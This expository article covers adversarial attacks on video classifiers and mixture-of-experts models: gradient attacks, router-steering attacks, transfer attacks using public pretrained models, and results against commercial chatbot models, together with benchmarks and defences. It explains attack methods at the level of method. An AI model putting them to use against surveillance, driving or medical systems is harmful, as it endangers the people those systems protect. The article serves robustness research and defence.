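# Why attacks on video recognition and mixture-of-experts models matter in surveillance, driving and medicine

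## How video models can be attacked, and what the case for defending them claims

Video recognition assigns labels, positions or alerts to what happens in a sequence of frames. Engineers usually do this with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called parameters, that they set by training the network on labelled examples. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) lists action recognition, content moderation, sports analytics and medical video analysis among the uses of video recognition.

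Someone can make such networks give wrong answers by deliberately altering the input, sometimes with a change too small for a person to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces this finding to work on spam filters in 2004, with a precursor in 1988. It dates an effective method against neural networks to 2013, when two research groups found it independently. Some researchers conclude that defending against such attacks should come first wherever a wrong label can injure someone, while others would put the effort elsewhere.

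### From clip to label

A video model receives a clip as an array of numbers with four dimensions: colour channels, frames, height and width. Sixteen colour frames of 112 by 112 pixels make 3 × 16 × 112 × 112 = 602,112 numbers, and an attacker might slightly change any of them.

Plinskiy and colleagues describe the typical steps in classifying a video. Software decodes the file, picks frames to form one or more clips, resizes and crops the frames, and rescales their colour values. The classifier gives each clip a score for every possible label. The software then combines the scores from all the clips and assigns the video the label with the highest combined score. An alarm system adds a threshold and sends an alert when the score for "fall" or "fight" passes it.

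A video model that takes 16 frames out of every 64 never receives the other 48, so an attacker who knows the sampling rule can alter only the frames the model uses. NIST divides attacks on video classifiers into sparse ones, which alter a few frames, and dense ones, which alter all of them. When the software combines results from several clips by voting, nine clean clips may outvote one altered clip, but if it averages their scores, one extreme score may change the result.

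The temporal structure of video may also let perturbations propagate from frame to frame and accumulate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer this as a premise in the introduction to *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, and how far it holds depends on the model's design. A tracker that begins each search where it last placed its target can carry an error forward, but a classifier that scores separate clips and averages the results has no memory through which an error could pass from one clip to the next.

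### Mixtures of experts

A dense model uses all its parameters on every input. A mixture of experts (MoE) contains several sub-networks, the experts, and a small network, the router, that decides which of them handle a given input. The idea dates from 1991. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, turned it into a layer with up to thousands of experts for language models. The output is a weighted sum:

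F(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and wᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. In the version that *EvoESAP* (2026) describes, the router scores all n experts, keeps the k highest scores, converts those into weights that add up to 1, and sets every other weight to zero. Suppose four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and k is 2. The first two receive weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The other two outputs would be multiplied by zero, so the computer need not run those experts.

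The time needed for an answer grows roughly with k, the number of experts active per input, while the model's capacity grows with n, the total number of experts. Shazeer and colleagues kept four experts active per input and raised the total to as many as 4,096 at roughly constant computation. Their largest model had a 24% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) than a model that used a similar amount of computation.

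In large language models, the router usually picks experts for each token, a small piece of the input, and does this in many layers of one network. The video classifiers that Wang and colleagues attack are simpler because each expert is a complete video network, and a lightweight router assigns whole clips to the experts.

Top-k selection can make the output jump after a tiny change to the input, which an attacker might exploit. If the second and third experts in the example scored 1.00 and 0.99, such a change could swap them. Shazeer and colleagues noticed these "theoretically scary discontinuities" and reported no trouble from them in practice, but they were not studying inputs designed to cause trouble. Wang and colleagues study such inputs and use them to attack the router directly.

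### The mathematics of a small change

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input chosen to make the model wrong. Write x for the clip, y for its correct label, F for the model and δ for the change. The loss L is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Training pushes it down; the attacker pushes it up:

maximise L(F(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

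The perturbation budget ε caps ‖δ‖, the size of the change. If ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any colour value, a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps, which is hard to see.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain why tiny changes to an image can change a model's output. The argument can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Take an image of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the products. A positive sum means "person" and a negative one means "empty". The clean image scores +2. An attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 8/255, about 0.031, and raises every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the sum by only 0.00031, but all 10,000 together lower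 it by 3.14, so the score drops to −1.14 and the classifier labels the scene "empty". Random noise of the same size would typically shift the sum by only about 0.03, because most of the changes would cancel out.

In general, the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so each additional pixel can add to it. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though they used a far larger ε of 0.25.

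Because a deep network has no single weight per pixel, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size ε in that direction. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) favour many smaller steps, and after each one they bring any pixel that has exceeded the budget back within it. This method, projected gradient descent (PGD), is a common baseline for new attacks.

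The linear argument may not explain why deep networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the argument's central assumption, that a network behaves linearly near an input. It found that clean images and their attacked copies lie on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the direction of attack than along a random one. The toy classifier shows that tiny changes can add up, but it is weak evidence about what goes wrong inside a video network.

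Studies measure the damage from attacks in different ways. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If a model classifies 80 of 100 videos correctly and an attack reduces that to 20, its clean accuracy is 80% and its robust accuracy is 20%. Plinskiy and colleagues calculate the attack success rate by dividing the number of new errors by the number of videos the model originally classified correctly. In this example, that is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Dividing by all 100 videos instead gives 60%. Success rates from different studies may not be comparable because the denominators can differ.

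### What the attacker must know and reach

Whether an attacker can solve the formula depends on what they know about the model and where they can access the video.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must reach |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's structure, parameters and gradients | The digital frames, before the model processes them |
| Black-box | At most the model's outputs for chosen inputs | The digital frames, and usually a way to submit many queries |
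| Transfer (a kind of black-box attack) | A different model that resembles the target | The digital frames of the target; queries are optional |
| Physical | Anything from full knowledge to none | The scene in front of the camera |
| Feed substitution | How the video travels to the model; nothing about the model itself | The camera, cable, network or app that delivers the video |

White-box attacks require the most knowledge of the target model, and NIST says that researchers study them chiefly to test a system against the worst case. Wang and colleagues use them for the same reason, since a model that withstands the strongest attacker can typically withstand weaker ones too. But a successful white-box attack on a laboratory model is little evidence of what an outsider could do to a surveillance camera in use.

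NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have, and recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Cloud services offer such an interface, but a traffic camera gives passers-by nothing to query, so an attacker would have to prepare the perturbation on another model and hope that it also works on the camera's model. A perturbation made for one video model often fails on another. *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (2021) argues that this happens because the perturbation fits the temporal patterns the first model relies on, and the second model may rely on others.

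Physical attacks don't require breaking into a system. NIST's examples include printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that mislead a road sign classifier. Researchers have since tested commercial cars with altered signs and projected images. These attacks are difficult because the change must work across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and cameras, and over many frames if the target is a video model.

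In feed substitution, the attacker replaces the camera's signal with other video. Making the model resistant to small perturbations doesn't help, because the model may be working perfectly on the wrong video. NIST's real-world cases include a related fraud, in which people showed a face-verification service deepfakes or recordings of someone else.

Attackers outside laboratories seem to prefer crude methods. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that passed 4,600 uncertain samples to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 of them as adversarial, and the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation.

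### Training against attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximise over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is the attack described above. For each training example, the computer searches for the most harmful change within the budget. The outer problem is ordinary training of the parameters θ on the altered examples, with their correct labels. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, their best model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried; on handwritten digits it kept more than 89%. The method takes much more computation than ordinary training, because every training step contains an attack. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*,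 put the extra computation at 100 to over 1,000 times. The method also usually lowers clean accuracy. It protects only against the changes that the inner problem allows, so a model hardened at 8/255 has not been trained against stickers or substituted footage.

The Lipschitz constant expresses sensitivity as a single number K, which bounds how much the output of a function g can change per unit of change in the input:

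‖g(x) − g(x + δ)‖ ≤ K ‖δ‖

For the toy classifier, with δ measured by its largest single change, K is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 100, and the score fell by 100 × 8/255, or about 3.14. If K had been below about 64, no change within the budget could have reduced a score of 2 to zero. A low K is therefore desirable, but it isn't enough to make a model good, since a model that gave every clip the same scores would have a K of zero. K is also hard to measure. Wang and colleagues approximate it by dividing the change in output under an attack by the size of the attack, which gives only a lower bound on K. If a router switches experts abruptly, no finite K holds at the switching point unless the experts give the same output there.

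### The argument for priority

Wang and colleagues write that such weaknesses pose serious risks to safety-critical uses of video such as autonomous driving and surveillance. The two works they cite there have titles about scene understanding for driving and the diagnosis of surveillance video, and neither title mentions attacks. Plinskiy and colleagues are more specific, suggesting that an attacker might evade content moderation, change the action that a surveillance system recognises, or suppress a safety-critical prediction while the video still looks plausible to a human viewer. All of these are possible in principle, but that is not enough to support the argument.

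Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that papers on defence had mostly studied abstract games unconnected to any specific security concern. They were criticising the use of ε, a fixed limit on how much an attacker may change the input. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, get past software that recognises the broadcast by cropping the picture or refilming a television screen. Their audience does not mind, so they have no need to keep the change small. Gilmer and colleagues also asked how errors from tiny perturbations differ, as a security problem, from a model's other errors. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the small-perturbation model applies to vision systems in actual use.

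Raff and colleagues quantified that last doubt. In their calculation, an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of inputs are attacks, and making the model robust lowers its accuracy by z. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model errs no more often under attack than at other times. If all errors are equally bad, the robust model breaks even at z = A × p. With 95% ordinary accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building, even without counting the cost of training.

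Raff and colleagues grant that some errors do more harm than others, and their equation is very sensitive to this difference. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error (one that nobody caused on purpose), the tolerable loss of accuracy at a 1% attack rate rises to nearly 48 percentage points. At one attack per million inputs, it shrinks to about a hundredth of a point. Setting priorities therefore requires an estimate of how often attacks will occur, as well as how severe they will be. But an average rate doesn't account for an attacker's ability to choose the moment when an error would do the most harm.

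The argument will be stronger in some settings than in others, whether the model is used in a laboratory classifier, a car, a drone, a school camera, a face check or an operating theatre. Each case can be judged by five questions.

1. Can the model's output lead to injury? What counts is the path from the label to an action, such as braking, sending police or moving an instrument.
2. Can someone alter what the model sees? A plausible attacker needs a motive as well as the knowledge and the reach that the attack requires.
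3. Has anyone produced the error on a fielded system, or only on a laboratory model? A fielded system adds its own cameras, compression and software, any of which may weaken an attack or open another route.
4. Would something outside the model catch it? A second sensor, a check on where the video came from or a person who looks before acting may stop an error that the model lets through, and may cost less than robust training.
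5. Are ordinary failures the larger danger? Bad light, odd angles and unfamiliar scenes cause errors without any attacker, and money spent on robustness may leave those as they are or, through lost accuracy, make them more common.

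## A common test of video classifiers under attack

Most evidence that video classifiers fail under attack comes from laboratories, and each laboratory has tended to choose its own models, videos and settings. Plinskiy and colleagues argue that this makes the published numbers hard to reproduce or compare. Their software package, VCR-Bench, runs 30 video classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences through one procedure. It can show how easily an attack produces errors in a laboratory model, but it doesn't measure whether such an error would injure anyone or whether an attacker could access the video.

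### How the test runs

For their main experiments, Plinskiy and colleagues drew 100 videos at random from Kinetics-400, a standard collection of short clips showing 400 kinds of human action. The software takes the same frames from a given video every time, so frame selection can't cause differences between runs. Any defence in the test alters the clip before the software resizes it and passes it to the classifier.

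The attack adjusts the clip after each response from the classifier until it succeeds or runs out of steps. White-box attacks get 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255, while black-box attacks get 200 steps. The software then classifies the attacked clip with the defence in place and records whether the label is still right, how visible the change is and how long the attack took.

The results depend heavily on whether the attacker takes the defence into account. In an adaptive attack, the loop includes the defence, so the attacker can search for changes that survive it. A non-adaptive attack runs the loop on the bare classifier and tests the perturbation against the defence only in the final check. A defence can therefore do very well in a non-adaptive test and still be nearly useless against an attacker who knows about it.

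### Accurate models are not much harder to fool

The results cover 19 of the 30 classifiers. These six show the range, with each model's figures averaged over all the attacks:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 68.89% | 26.98% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 66.02% | 28.59% |
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% |
| TSN | 67.84% | 58.41% | 28.21% |
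| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% |
| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% |

UniFormerV2 has the best clean accuracy of all 19 models, nearly 24 percentage points above the older TSM, but it does slightly worse than TSM under attack.

Across the 19 models, clean accuracy has almost no correlation with attack success rate (about −0.15). Its correlation with robust accuracy is stronger, at about 0.6, partly because videos that a model misclassifies even without an attack also count against its robust accuracy. Much of the correlation also comes from R(2+1)D, which scores poorly on both measures, and without it the figure drops to about 0.4. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how easily an attacker could fool a classifier.

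TAdaFormer is the exception that most needs explaining. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that it is harder to manipulate because the way it combines evidence across frames adapts to the video. That may be right, but the 19 models also differ in size, training and much else, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. Attacks on TAdaFormer used an average of 18.9 of their 20 steps, against 12.5 for UniFormerV2, so many presumably ran out of steps and might have succeeded with more. TAdaFormer's lead over TSM could be chance, though its lead over UniFormerV2 is less likely to be, because a success rate near 50% on about 80 correctly classified videos has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

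The averages also mix attacks of very different strength. Five of the seven attacks in the results leave undefended models with less than 10% robust accuracy, while the other two leave them with 65% and 67%. A model with an average attack success rate of 69% therefore probably fails almost completely under the strong attacks and hardly at all under the weak ones. The results for the strong attacks are more useful for a worst-case estimate.

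### Defences that alter the video

All ten defences in VCR-Bench transform the input and leave the classifier unchanged, unlike adversarial training, which researchers have tried on mixtures of experts. The results include six of these defences, and the table gives robust accuracy, averaged over the models, for four of the seven attacks. I-FGSM repeats the fast gradient sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues many times, MI-FGSM adds momentum so that each step builds on earlier ones, and ST-Adv bends the picture slightly instead of recolouring it. The fourth attack, Korhonen, is named after its lead author.

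| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen | ST-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 9.2% | 67.0% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 22.5% | 58.0% | 63.5% |
| Crop and resize | 9.2% | 16.1% | 56.0% | 71.4% |
| Flip | 5.5% | 8.5% | 10.9% | 66.6% |
| Shuffled frames | 5.3% | 8.8% | 24.9% | 67.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 9.5% | 34.7% | 61.8% |
| Temporal median | 3.8% | 4.8% | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Rotation does best against I-FGSM, but the models still misclassify 86% of the videos. The temporal median does worse than no defence under all seven attacks.

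Filtering over time can fail because an attacker can change every frame. A temporal median replaces each pixel with the middle value from several neighbouring frames. Suppose a pixel has the values 100, 102 and 101 in three successive frames, so the median is 101. If an attacker adds 8 to the second frame only, the values become 100, 110 and 101, and the median is still 101. But the budget of 8/255 limits how far each value may move and allows changes to every frame. If the attacker adds 8 to all three frames, the values become 108, 110 and 109, and the median rises by the full 8.

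An adaptive attacker doesn't have to work this out by hand. Write T for the filter. The attacker solves the same problem as before with T placed inside it:

maximise L(F(T(x + δ)), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The median of an odd number of inputs always equals one of them, so the gradient passes straight through to that frame, and the attacker can use it to work out what to change. Blur is even easier to attack because it is only a weighted average. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. The filter may also remove detail that the classifier needs. Under ST-Adv, which does little harm, the median lowers accuracy by about five percentage points. This would help explain why it ends up less accurate than using no defence.

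Plinskiy and colleagues intended to mark every defence result as adaptive or non-adaptive, but didn't in their table. The 58% for rotation against the Korhonen attack could therefore mean either that rotation is a real obstacle or that the attacker didn't account for it.

In *FMVP*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked C3D, an early video classifier, on two collections of action clips, UCF-101 and HMDB-51. They then applied each defence and counted how many of the fooled clips C3D got right again. Against ordinary PGD at 8/255, shuffling the frames restored 74% of the fooled clips from UCF-101 and 71% of those from HMDB-51. Shuffling restored only 6% and 5% against DiffHammer, an adaptive attack that approximates gradients through the defence and averages over its randomness.

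Their own defence replaces part of the clip with random noise and has a generative network fill in the gaps, which is meant to break up the perturbation while keeping the scene. The version that does not assume a particular attack restored 78% and 89% of fooled clips under PGD, and 31% and 33% under DiffHammer. The DiffHammer figures were the best adaptive result in the comparison, but about two thirds of the fooled clips were still misclassified. The cleaning takes at least 1.44 seconds per video on a powerful consumer graphics card, against nearly 36 seconds for the slowest rival. This might be acceptable for checking uploads but is awkward for an alarm that must keep up with a live camera. *VideoPure* (2025) also cleans video with a generative model. VCR-Bench includes it in its software but not in its defence results.

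### What the benchmark leaves out

Plinskiy and colleagues acknowledge that they used only 100 videos from a single dataset, at one perturbation budget, and they warn that longer or stronger attacks might change the rankings. All the perturbations are digital, which is realistic for content moderation, where the uploader controls the file, but much less so for a camera in a corridor or a car.

The published attack results also omit the software's query-only methods, which matter most for an outside attacker. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) fill part of this gap in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one program to pick the frames to alter and another to pick the patch within each frame, using only the scores the target model returned. They fooled TSM, TSN and C3D on 81% to 100% of the clips, depending on the dataset and the kind of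 distortion. The average number of queries was below 1,000 in 13 of 18 combinations, but it reached 8,710 in one.

### One public model behind many products

An attacker who cannot query the target model might still have a copy of most of it, because developers usually download a public model pretrained on a huge collection of video and add a smaller network for their own task. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines an attacker who downloads the same public model but knows nothing about the developer's task.

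The product consists of a public model, f, and a part that the developer adds, g. The public model turns a clip x into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and the product's answer is g(f(x)). An ordinary transfer attack needs a substitute for the whole system, including labels and training data like the victim's. Lu and colleagues attack only f, by looking for a small change δ that moves f(x + δ) as far as possible from f(x). As a result, g receives the wrong numbers, whatever it was built to do. The loss has two further terms: one makes altered frames hard to match with their originals, and the other breaks the continuity between successive frames. Most of the strength these terms add to the attack comes from the matching term.

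Lu and colleagues mainly attacked four systems that find when each action starts and ends in a long video. They scored the systems by mean average precision, which rises when a system finds the right actions at the right times and falls when it makes false detections. They prepared the attack on VideoMAE, a public model, with a budget of 8/255 and only four steps. On a standard dataset, the attack cut the score of AdaTAD, the best detector, from 53.17% to 3.05%, compared with 14.17% under the strongest earlier attack. The other three detectors fell from about 50% to below 1%.

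Unlike AdaTAD, the other three models use VideoMAE's embeddings unchanged, so the attacker has an exact copy of the part that processes the video. AdaTAD uses a version of VideoMAE retrained for the task, which differs somewhat from the public copy. It held up better than the others against every attack in the comparison, though only slightly better against the new one.

Shared pretrained models therefore increase exposure to attack. A company may keep its own additions secret and block queries to its product, but an attacker may still have a copy of the largest component. Perturbations prepared on one public model can also harm every product built on it, though the attacker has to know or guess which model that is. In these experiments, the attack started from the same model that the victims used, so an attacker with "no task knowledge" still knew the underlying model. *FeatureFool* (Tang,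 Xiao and colleagues, 2025) likewise used public pretrained models and fooled C3D and I3D on 70% to 74% of clips without any queries.

Simple filters did somewhat better here than in VCR-Bench. When Lu and colleagues dropped, jittered, smoothed and resampled frames, the four detectors' average score under the new attack rose from between 1% and 3% to 13.1%. Once the attack accounted for these changes, the average fell to 10.1%. Without any attack, it was about 50%.

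### Commercial and newer models

The commercial models were a harder test because outsiders don't know what they contain. Lu and colleagues prepared the attack on SigLIP, a public image encoder, doubled the budget to 16/255 and asked two chatbot models to recognise actions in video. The attack changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's. Against LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, the attack prepared on the same encoder had a success rate of 76.06% at half the budget. The percentages for the commercial models are rough, because the task had only 100 videos and the percentages count only answers that were correct before the attack. Still, they show that the attack can work on closed models, though with a lower success rate and a more visible change to the video.

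Both companies have since released newer models, and the published attacks on those appear to use mostly still images. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used through their normal web pages, all describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Newer models may still resist attacks better than older ones. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that one existing attack on pairs of images and text succeeded 69.01% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano but 32.92% on GPT-5 Nano, and 68.57% on GPT-4.1 Mini but 47.44% on GPT-5 Mini. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which includes GPT-5.4 among its targets, finds that plain transfer works less well on commercial models because they differ more from the public model on which the attacker practises. It gets better results by combining several public models and varying the input.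 These results don't show how well the newest commercial models would resist attacks on video.

In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) used white-box access to a newer open model, Qwen3-VL, to try to make it describe one video as if it were another. They adjusted the pixels until the model's internal representation of each part of the picture resembled that of the same part of the target video. An attack succeeded only if the model named the target video's main content, confirmed that it was present and denied that the real content was. With a budget of 1/255, which lets each colour value move by at most one step, this worked for 35.9% of 128 pairs of videos. In 70.3% of pairs, the model at least confirmed the target content. Some of the failed attacks would also mislead people. In one case, the target video showed someone peeling potatoes, and the model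 described someone peeling a cylindrical object with a knife in the outdoor setting of the original film scene.

On still images the same budget produced almost no complete replacements. This contrast is surprising because *VidDoS* (2026) argues that video language models dilute faint noise spread over the whole picture by skipping frames and pooling the rest, and it therefore uses a concentrated patch. The two results may be compatible, because Zhang and colleagues knew the model's sampling rate and altered exactly the frames it would take. A model set to a different rate would pick up unaltered frames. They also fed the frames directly to the model and did not test whether the perturbation survives video compression, which could easily erase changes of a single colour step.

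## An experiment on a mixture-of-experts video classifier

An attacker can cause a mixture of experts to give a wrong answer either by making the chosen expert misclassify the clip, as with any other network, or by making the router choose an expert that handles the clip badly. Wang and colleagues, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, attacked the router and the experts separately and then together. They also devised a training method to defend against these attacks.

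The test clips came from UCF-101 (2012), which covers 101 kinds of human action, and HMDB-51 (2011), which covers 51. Each classifier had four experts, and the router sent every clip to one of them (top-1 selection). In the main comparison, each expert was a 3D ResNet-18, a fairly small network whose filters span several frames. The attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker knew the parameters of the router and all four experts. The figures below are for UCF-101.

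### How a small change can switch experts

Suppose that a router gives four experts scores of 2.0, 1.7, 0.4 and −0.5, and only the expert with the highest score processes the clip. An attacker then finds a small perturbation that lowers the first score to 1.8 and raises the second to 1.9, so the clip goes to the second expert instead of the first. If the first expert gives "fall" a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.3, the switch alone lowers the output by 0.5, even if neither expert's own output changes. An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 then does not go off.

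A router that mixed all four experts would react much less. When the scores are converted into weights that add up to 1, the first two experts get about 0.49 and 0.37 from the original scores, and about 0.41 and 0.45 from the altered ones. The probability of "fall" then drops by only about 0.04. *Divided We Fall* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, uses such soft weighting to avoid the brittle boundaries of hard routing. However, soft weighting loses the computational savings of top-k selection.

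A switch does more harm the worse the other expert handles the clip. If the second expert had also given "fall" 0.8, the attacker would have gained nothing. *FaceMoE* (2026), a study of face recognition in low-resolution images, measured how much wrong routing reduces accuracy when no attacker is involved. Switching the experts lowered the share of faces whose top match was correct from 76.18% to 69.68%, while removing one expert lowered it by only about one percentage point. In language models, *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) sent each token to middle-ranked experts instead of the top ones. This raised the loss, and training for such mistakes made the rise 4.3% smaller. Neither study searched for the most harmful switch, as an attacker would.

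### Attacking the router and the experts

Wang and colleagues start from PGD, the method that takes many small steps up the gradient, and change it in two ways. The first change is to the loss. For an expert E and a clip x with the correct label y, they use:

CE(E(x + δ), y) + λ · MSE(E(x), E(x + δ)) / MSE(x, x + δ)

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss, and MSE is the mean squared difference between two sets of numbers. The fraction measures how far the output moves relative to the input, and λ sets its weight. Apart from a constant factor, the square root of the fraction is the lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant described earlier. The attacker looks for a change to the input that makes the answer wrong and moves the output far relative to the size of the change. Near a point where the router switches experts, the fraction can become very large, because the output jumps while the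 input hardly changes.

The second change gives each frame its own step size, so the attack can take larger steps in frames where the model is more sensitive. Ordinary PGD uses the same step size for every frame. The perturbation budget still limits the total change.

The router has no correct action label to move away from, so the router attack, which Wang and colleagues call TLGA-R, steers the clip towards the expert that the router scores lowest. In the example, that is the fourth expert, with −0.5. It is harder to reach than the second expert, but it has probably been trained on few clips of this kind, so it is more likely to be wrong. The joint attack, J-TLGA, searches for a single perturbation that misdirects the router and misleads the experts.

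The victim in the first set of results was a mixture that had already undergone ordinary adversarial training. It classified 49.78% of unaltered clips correctly. The table gives its robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255:

| Target | Ordinary PGD | Lipschitz loss and per-frame steps | The same, steered to the lowest-scored expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 42.20% | 23.52% | 18.13% (TLGA-R) |
| Experts | 31.98% | 28.11% | – |
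| Whole model, as one function | 22.09% | 15.05% | – |
| Router and experts jointly | – | 7.03% | 4.95% (J-TLGA) |

Ordinary PGD succeeds on about 56% of the clips that the model first classified correctly, and J-TLGA succeeds on about 90%, using VCR-Bench's measure of success. The two changes to PGD explain part of this difference. Against the whole model, the Lipschitz loss alone lowers robust accuracy from 22.09% to 20.66%, the per-frame steps alone lower it to 18.79%, and the two together lower it to 15.05%. Targeting the router and the experts as separate parts lowers it further to 7.03%, a larger drop than either change achieves on its own.

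An attack on the whole model probably misses so much because the switch uses top-1 selection, so only the chosen expert runs. The gradient then contains information about how to make that expert wrong, but not about what the other three would answer. In the example, an attacker could not learn from it that the second expert gives "fall" only 0.3.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case with still images in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*. Their mixture of four ResNet-18 experts, which had no adversarial training, kept a robust accuracy of 52.54% on CIFAR-10 when they attacked the whole model with PGD at 8/255. When they computed perturbations against the experts alone and applied them to the whole model, accuracy fell to 3.11%. PGD against the whole model could have found those same perturbations but did not, so 52.54% greatly overstated the model's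 robustness. AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, lowered accuracy to 14.25%, still about 11 points higher than the attack on the experts did. Testing with PGD alone may therefore make a mixture of experts look robust when it has almost no resistance to attack.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also concluded that experts are much weaker than routers, because perturbations aimed at the router still left 54.67% accuracy. They attribute this to the experts' greater complexity, since their router is a single layer. In the video experiment, ordinary PGD also did more damage when aimed at the experts, leaving 31.98% accuracy compared with 42.20% when aimed at the router. The specialised attacks reversed this, leaving 28.11% when aimed at the experts and 18.13% when aimed at the router. The two models differ in several respects, and only the video model had undergone adversarial training, but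 a router may still appear strong only because the attack used to test it was weak.

The same doubt applies to *FaceMoE*, which reports that small perturbations hardly affect its router. Under three common attacks, each of its three experts still received between 32.6% and 34.6% of the image pieces. But these shares would stay the same if 1,000 pieces moved from the first expert to the second and another 1,000 moved the other way, even though 2,000 pieces would have gone to the wrong expert. The three attacks were also general ones that did not target the router.

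### Training in three steps

Ordinary adversarial training treats the model as a single function, so it never fixes weaknesses that the attack on the whole model does not expose. J-TLAT, the defence developed by Wang and colleagues, therefore has three steps in each pass over the training data.

1. It alters clips so as to mislead the router and adjusts only the router's parameters, so that the router's scores stay steady under attack.
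2. It runs the router attack, notes the two experts that now have the highest scores, and trains those two on clips altered to mislead them. Their loss includes the Lipschitz fraction, which training pushes down.
3. It carries out adversarial training on the complete model, so that the repaired parts also work together.

The second step picks the experts to which an attacker could send the clip. Suppose the router attack changed the scores in the example to 0.3, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.6. The fourth and third experts would then be the weak ones, and they would be trained on a clip they might never have received in ordinary training. If an attacker later forced the router to switch to one of them, that expert would be more likely to label the clip correctly.

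Wang and colleagues compared this with ordinary adversarial training of a dense network and of a mixture. A further version, TLAT, trains the whole mixture against the stronger attack but leaves out the separate steps for the router and the experts. All robust accuracies are again at 8/255, and GFLOPs are billions of arithmetic operations:

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | TLGA-R | J-TLGA | GFLOPs |
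|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary adversarial training | 54.51% | 24.84% | 23.30% | – | – | 4.790 |
| Mixture, ordinary adversarial training | 49.23% | 19.23% | 21.43% | 18.24% | 6.15% | 1.831 |
| Mixture, TLAT | 51.65% | 30.22% | 22.64% | 26.37% | 9.78% | 1.831 |
| Mixture, J-TLAT | 54.29% | 36.37% | 34.29% | 51.87% | 33.96% | 1.831 |

J-TLAT keeps 33.96% accuracy under the joint attack, compared with 6.15% for ordinary adversarial training. Training on a stronger attack explains little of this improvement, since TLAT reaches only 9.78%. Most of it comes from treating the router and the weak experts separately. The mixture-of-experts model also improves against attacks it was not trained on. Its accuracy rises from 21.43% to 34.29% under AutoAttack and from 25.05% to 37.36% under an attack based on temporal translation.

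With J-TLAT, the mixture's clean accuracy is 54.29%, five points higher than with ordinary adversarial training and almost equal to the dense network's. The mixture also needs 62% less computation per answer than the dense network. This saving comes from the mixture design, so it also applies with ordinary adversarial training. Training with J-TLAT probably takes a lot of computation, because each of its three steps includes its own attack.

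The results for the same attack differ slightly between the two tables. Under J-TLGA, the mixture with ordinary adversarial training scores 4.95% in one and 6.15% in the other, and under PGD it scores 22.09% and 19.23%. Its clean accuracy also differs, at 49.78% and 49.23%, so the figures may come from separate training runs. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 0.11, which suggests the test set had about 910 clips. With that many clips, a figure near 34% has a sampling margin of about plus or minus three points. Differences of two or three points between methods could therefore be due to chance, but a rise of nearly 28 points is far too large for that.

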